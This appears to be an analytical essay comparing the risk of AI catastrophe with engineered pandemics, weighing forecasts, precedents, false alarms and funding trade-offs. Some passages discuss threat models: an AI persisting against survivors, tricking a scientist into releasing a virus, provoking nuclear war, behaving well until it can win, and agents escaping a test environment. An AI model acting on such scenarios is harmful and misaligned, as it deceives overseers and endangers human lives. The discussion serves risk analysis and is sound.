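Unlike a pathogen, a capable AI system with bad aims might see which defences were working and change its methods. This ability would matter most near the end of a catastrophe. In Scientific American, Vermeer points out that a disease killing 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, over 160 times the tournament's extinction threshold.

A simple calculation shows how much persistence could matter. Suppose 20 communities cut themselves off, and a disease has a single 50% chance of reaching each one. The probability that it reaches all 20 is 0.5^20, or about one in a million. Now suppose an AI system can make ten separate attempts on each community, each with a 50% chance of success. Each community then has about a 0.1% chance of surviving, and the probability that none survives is 98%. The difference comes entirely from the repeated attempts,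 since each attempt has the same odds in both cases. These figures are invented, and real communities would learn from failed attempts.

To keep trying, an AI system would need electricity, robots or human helpers, and a motive. People often take the motive for granted. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, warns that people tend to think they understand AI much better than they do. He calls one mistake the "giant cheesecake fallacy". A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but that doesn't mean the future will be full of them, because the superintelligence would also have to want them. Similarly, being able to hunt down survivors doesn't mean an AI system would do so.

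AI systems would not need to hunt people down if their industry killed people as a side effect, a possibility that a 2023 Vox article also raises. But that could happen only after AI systems had taken over much of the world's industry.

Human attackers can plan too, and a group could release a second pathogen once people had adapted to the first. But such attackers fall ill, run out of money and get caught, and Broad and Metz add that fear of retaliation restrains governments. An AI system's ability to plan could also help the defenders, because a system that weighs its options might respond to threats or offers, which a virus can't do, as long as people still had something to threaten or offer.

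Experts disagree about how far planning could overcome physical obstacles. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, says a superintelligent system might trick a scientist into making and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, replies that biological work is so delicate that the project would more likely fail. If it were not so delicate, he argues, designing drugs would be easy. Xing's objection is convincing for any single attempt but weaker if the system could fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

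The planning argument therefore supports the claim that an AI catastrophe would be more lethal once it began. It also gives some support to the claim that such a catastrophe is harder to prevent, because a safeguard that stopped one attempt might not stop the next. It gives no reason to think that an AI catastrophe is more likely to begin.

### Losing the future without dying

Ord's estimates of 1 in 10 for unaligned AI and 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics cover every way in which humanity could permanently lose its potential. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, he judged that the news on both risks since his book had been mixed, with no clear direction for either.

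This broad definition tends to make AI look like the greater risk, because AI could permanently disempower people without killing them. Permanent disempowerment is also the usual answer when Benthall asks what could possibly be "similarly bad" to extinction.

Using a broader definition of existential catastrophe raises the estimated probability of one from AI because more outcomes count, but it doesn't raise the expected number of deaths. It supports calling AI "more lethal" only if "lethal" covers destroying humanity's future as well as killing people. A fair comparison would also broaden the definition for disease, to include a pandemic whose survivors never recover or end up under permanent tyranny.

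Forecasters may also count too many harms as existential. The philosopher Nir Eisikovits, quoted in Semafor's *Researchers think there’s a 5% chance AI could wipe out humanity*, worries less about machines making world-altering decisions than about people who stop making decisions themselves and slowly lose important skills. That would be a loss, but people can relearn skills. If forecasters counted every such decline as an existential catastrophe, their figure for AI would rise even though AI had become no more dangerous.

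### The missing precedent

Unlike AI, disease has killed on a vast scale. Ord estimates that Covid has killed more than 25 million people, and says that credible investigations are about evenly split on whether the virus came from a laboratory. A virus like the one Etzioni describes may therefore have escaped already. AI agents also escaped from a test environment in the July attack on Hugging Face, but they killed nobody.

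This is good evidence for Etzioni's actual claim, which was about millions of deaths. Stuart Russell, who is far more worried about AI, partly agrees about timing. He told AFP that existential fears are not about current systems, and that in the next year or two the greater risk is human misuse, such as an AI-assisted terrorist attack (Prothom Alo). The two might give similar forecasts for 2027 and very different ones for 2050.

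The record is much weaker evidence about extinction. Every pandemic known to have killed millions was either natural or of disputed origin, so an engineered pandemic, like an AI catastrophe, has no clear precedent. Dismissing AI only because it has never caused a global catastrophe would mean dismissing engineered pathogens as well.

The AI record is also short. ChatGPT came out about four years ago. Even if the risk of an AI catastrophe had been 5% in each of those years, the chance of getting through all four safely would have been 81% (0.95⁴). The systems that worry Russell don't exist yet, so the safety of today's systems is weak evidence about them. Business Today's *Could AI really kill us all?* describes a similar exchange between two writers at *MIT Technology Review*. One sees no realistic way for present-day AI to kill everyone, while the other replies that some things once dismissed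 as speculation have since happened.

A more abstract reply is that no species can look back on its own extinction. Suppose half of all species like ours destroyed themselves within a century of inventing some technology. Every species that looked back on that century would still find that it had survived. Our own survival is therefore poor evidence that extinction was unlikely.

That reply is correct, but it doesn't justify more pessimism about AI in particular, since it applies equally to pathogens, nuclear weapons and asteroids. It also doesn't explain the absence of smaller disasters, because people would survive to record an accident that killed a million. If AI disasters came in all sizes, as epidemics do, we would expect to see many small ones before a fatal one, so their absence would be mildly reassuring. It would not reassure people who expect a capable system to behave well until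 it can win, because they think the first great disaster could be the fatal one.

Yudkowsky noted that nobody can use past statistics to assign AI catastrophes a small annual probability, as astronomers can for asteroid strikes, and concluded that this makes them "more worrisome, not less". NASA can put the chance of a civilisation-ending asteroid impact this century at essentially zero, according to Broad and Metz, and nobody can do a comparable calculation for AI. Yudkowsky is right that this ignorance doesn't rule out catastrophe, but it doesn't make a high estimate correct either.

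Some critics think the lack of evidence makes the forecast unscientific. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies AI's effects on society, told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. Nobody can safely test the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, but researchers can test some of the steps that would lead to that outcome, such as whether AI systems pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Several of those tests have had worrying results. The computing professor Hussein Abbass calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". If he is right, the same objection applies to low percentages and to the percentages given for engineered pandemics.

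### Alarms that came to nothing

Many warnings about new technology have proved wrong or exaggerated. Some people feared that a particle collider would destroy the Earth. Others expected the "millennium bug", a fault in how computers stored dates, to bring down essential services in 2000. An outsider who hears that AI might end the world could reasonably ask why this warning should be different.

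A list of false alarms doesn't by itself justify a forecast near zero. If something hasn't happened in n trials, a rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimates the chance that it will happen on the next trial as 1 ÷ (n + 2). After 20 false alarms, the chance that the next one is real would be 1 in 22, or about 4.5%, which is close to Carlsmith's original 5% for AI. The agreement is a coincidence, because the rule wrongly treats all alarms as alike and ignores the fact that nobody would be alive to count a true extinction alarm. But the calculation does show that "they were wrong before" is a weaker argument than it seems.

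The reason an alarm came to nothing also matters. Physicists could use well-tested theories and observations to show that colliders were safe. Programmers spent years repairing the millennium bug, so its mild effects don't show that the danger was imaginary. Both kinds of reason apply to climate change. Ord says the risk of an existential catastrophe from it has fallen partly because people cut their emissions below what they would otherwise have been. It has also fallen because scientists found that the worst outcomes had always been less likely than they feared. They had long thought that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would probably warm the planet by 1.5°C to 4.5°C, and have narrowed that range to 2.5°C to 4°C.

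Physicists used existing theory to rule out danger from colliders, but no existing theory can do this for AI, and nobody has finished fixing the problems that might make it dangerous. Past false alarms are a reason to ask for better evidence and perhaps to lower the probability of an AI catastrophe somewhat, but they don't show how lethal one would be or how hard it would be to prevent. Some past warnings also came true. Epidemiologists had warned for years of a serious pandemic before Covid arrived, which helps Etzioni's side of the comparison.

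### Explaining the fear away

James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, offers a psychological explanation for alarm about AI. He told Broad and Metz that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. People worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. He said AI causes great concern because it "is obviously not understood and not under our perceived control".

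We can tell that people misjudge the risk of flying by comparing death rates for planes and cars. There is no such rate for AI catastrophes, so Hammitt's point can explain why people fear them but not whether that fear is excessive. An engineered pandemic is also unfamiliar and beyond most people's control, so the bias should raise both forecasts. It might raise the forecast for AI more, because everyone has some experience of illness and none of superintelligence.

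Unfamiliarity can also make people underrate a danger. Ord recalls that in 2019 it was almost unthinkable that a global disaster would upend daily life for years. In the 2023 poll that asked Americans which dangers might end the human race, AI ranked behind asteroids, which is odd if people generally exaggerate new and poorly understood dangers.

Zack Korman, the founder of an AI security company, was at Oxford when some of today's fears about AI took shape there, and he has a different explanation. He says too many people now "interpret all events in light of this story". Ord's 2024 talk is a fair test of this complaint. Ord accepted that the scenario in his book didn't directly apply to language models, because they aren't inherently agents and have learned a lot about human values from what people write. He considered the shift to language models mixed, the race between large companies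 bad, and the growing interest of governments good, and he left his estimate at 1 in 10.

Ord's forecast hasn't changed despite so much news, and a critic could say that he is ignoring it. Ord's defence is that he had rounded his figures, usually to the nearest factor of ten, so only a very large change would move them. He also expected people to build powerful agents out of language models, as companies have since done. Ord did adjust his reasoning in response to events, but not by enough to change a figure rounded so heavily.

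Others suspect a financial motive, because frightening claims make AI look powerful just as Anthropic and OpenAI prepare to sell shares to the public. Business Today replies that calling your own product a possible catastrophe is hardly an obvious marketing strategy. Neither point settles much, since people can believe something true for bad reasons, and all these explanations affect only how far to trust particular people's probability estimates.

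### Making other dangers worse, or better

AI could kill people through hazards that already exist. Russell says an AI system that treated humans as an obstacle could use robots to make and spread new pathogens, or trick people into starting a nuclear war. Ord also worries that AI will help more people make biological weapons.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that companies' safety assessments may create false confidence because they rely on the assumption that developing weapons requires hands-on skill that nobody can learn from text. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemistry to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can master difficult practical work, but it is limited evidence about biology, where most of the novices in the Boston trial failed even with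 AI's help.

If Brent and McKelvey are right, some kind of catastrophe is more likely. But the forecasts for engineered pandemics and AI both rise, so this is a weak reason to call AI the worse threat and a better reason to work on both.

AI might also reduce other dangers. Yudkowsky feared that people who underestimated AI would neglect their best hope against other threats to survival. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues suggest in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that a well-designed AI could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear dangers. In his chapter, Yudkowsky says he would prefer safe AI to come before molecular nanotechnology, because safe AI would help people to handle nanotechnology, but nanotechnology wouldn't help them to make AI safe. The same reasoning applies to disease, because better vaccines wouldn't help people to control AI.

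These benefits could justify building AI even if it is dangerous. Suppose, using invented figures, that all other hazards carry a 4% chance of an existential catastrophe this century, and that advanced AI would halve that chance. If AI added a 3% risk of its own, the total would rise from 4% to about 5%. If it added only 1%, the total would fall to about 3%. The benefits don't change the risk from AI itself in either case, so someone can be optimistic about AI's overall effect and still give it the most pessimistic forecast of any hazard.

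On these figures, delaying AI also has a downside. If AI's benefits were spread evenly over the century, waiting ten years would forgo a tenth of the two-point reduction, or 0.2 percentage points. The delay would be worthwhile if researchers used it to cut AI's own risk from 3% to 2.5%, a gain of 0.5 points, but not if they learned nothing.

### Forecasts, fatalism and planning for the worst

A pessimistic forecast is a claim about probability, whereas fatalism is the belief that nothing people do will change the outcome. A person can hold either one without the other. Suppose one forecaster gives AI a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if companies carry on as they are and a 2% chance under strict controls, and thinks each course equally likely. Her overall forecast is

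0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 2% = 6%.

Her colleague puts the risk at 3% whatever governments do. His forecast is lower than hers, but he is the fatalist of the two because he thinks controls would achieve nothing. That is an extreme version of the view that an AI catastrophe is hard to prevent.

Few prominent pessimists are fatalists. Soares told Scripps News that everyone dying is "the most likely outcome", but he also campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence, which would be pointless if he thought the outcome was fixed. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) catalogues ways AI could kill all or almost all humans, but it says these events aren't inevitable and aims to win public support for preventing them.

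Planning for the worst case doesn't require thinking it likely. Yudkowsky notes that a civil engineer needs to show only that a bridge will hold at least 30 tons. The engineer doesn't have to predict that a 30-ton lorry will ever cross it. In the same chapter, he advises AI designers to imagine that a system could do almost anything, and to reject any design that would hurt people if it had such power. A designer could follow this advice while thinking that such power was very unlikely.

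Safety margins cost money, however, and nobody can afford to prepare for every imaginable disaster. Vermeer rejects shutting AI down as a precaution, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He still supports AI safety research, partly because it would also reduce smaller but more certain harms. A reader who put AI's risk as high as Soares does would reach a different conclusion from the same reasoning, so the argument about worst cases depends on the forecast.

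Preparation also has to happen early. In *The Precipice*, Ord expected that humanity would unite against an obvious common threat. Some of that happened during Covid, but he says it lasted only a few months before people divided along familiar national and political lines.

The Vox article argues against exaggerating a danger to get people to prepare, because people need an accurate picture of a problem to solve it. An inflated forecast for AI could lead a government to choose the wrong defences, or to ignore the next warning if the predicted disaster does not happen.

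### Does AI take attention from pandemics?

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from more urgent problems. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted by Semafor, called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asked for action on biased decisions, lost jobs and the misuse of facial recognition. The editorial was about AI, but the same complaint could apply to pandemics, since ministers and donors have limited time and money.

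According to Ord, biosecurity specialists expected Covid to bring a rush of spending on protection against future pandemics, followed by years of neglect, but the rush never came. He says spending was disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States. Alarm about AI can't explain much of this, because it became widespread only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, almost three years into the pandemic. The number of biosecurity specialists at the White House later fell as concern about AI grew, but the fall also followed a change of president, and there is no sign that their posts went to AI specialists instead.

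Several policies suggest that concern about AI can help with pandemics. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 told agencies to develop standards for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 also called for federally funded institutions to use suppliers that screen orders, and the rules of November 2026 now require it. In *Infinite Potential*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report on RAND exercises about how the American government might respond to very advanced AI. The capabilities they propose include better biological surveillance and early warning systems, which would also detect natural outbreaks.

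These examples are mostly rules and proposals, not budgets. They also favour the parts of pandemic preparedness that involve AI. Checks on DNA orders don't protect against a disease that comes from bats or provide funding for hospital beds.

Competition for private donors' money is probably fiercer. According to Ord, the MacArthur Foundation had provided about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear arms control. When it withdrew, the field's funding roughly halved and experts left for other careers. He doesn't blame AI for this, but it shows how quickly a small field can shrink when one large donor changes priorities. Groups that work on the most extreme pandemics could lose funding and experts in the same way if their donors moved to AI.

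Donors can avoid part of this conflict by funding work that helps against both dangers. Vermeer recommends better pandemic surveillance to reduce the risk of extinction, whether or not AI is the cause. Ord favours cleaner indoor air and the genetic sequencing of waste water, which could reveal an unfamiliar pathogen before anyone had symptoms. Research on controlling AI systems has no such immediate use against disease, so a foundation with a fixed budget still has to choose between some AI projects and some pandemic ones.
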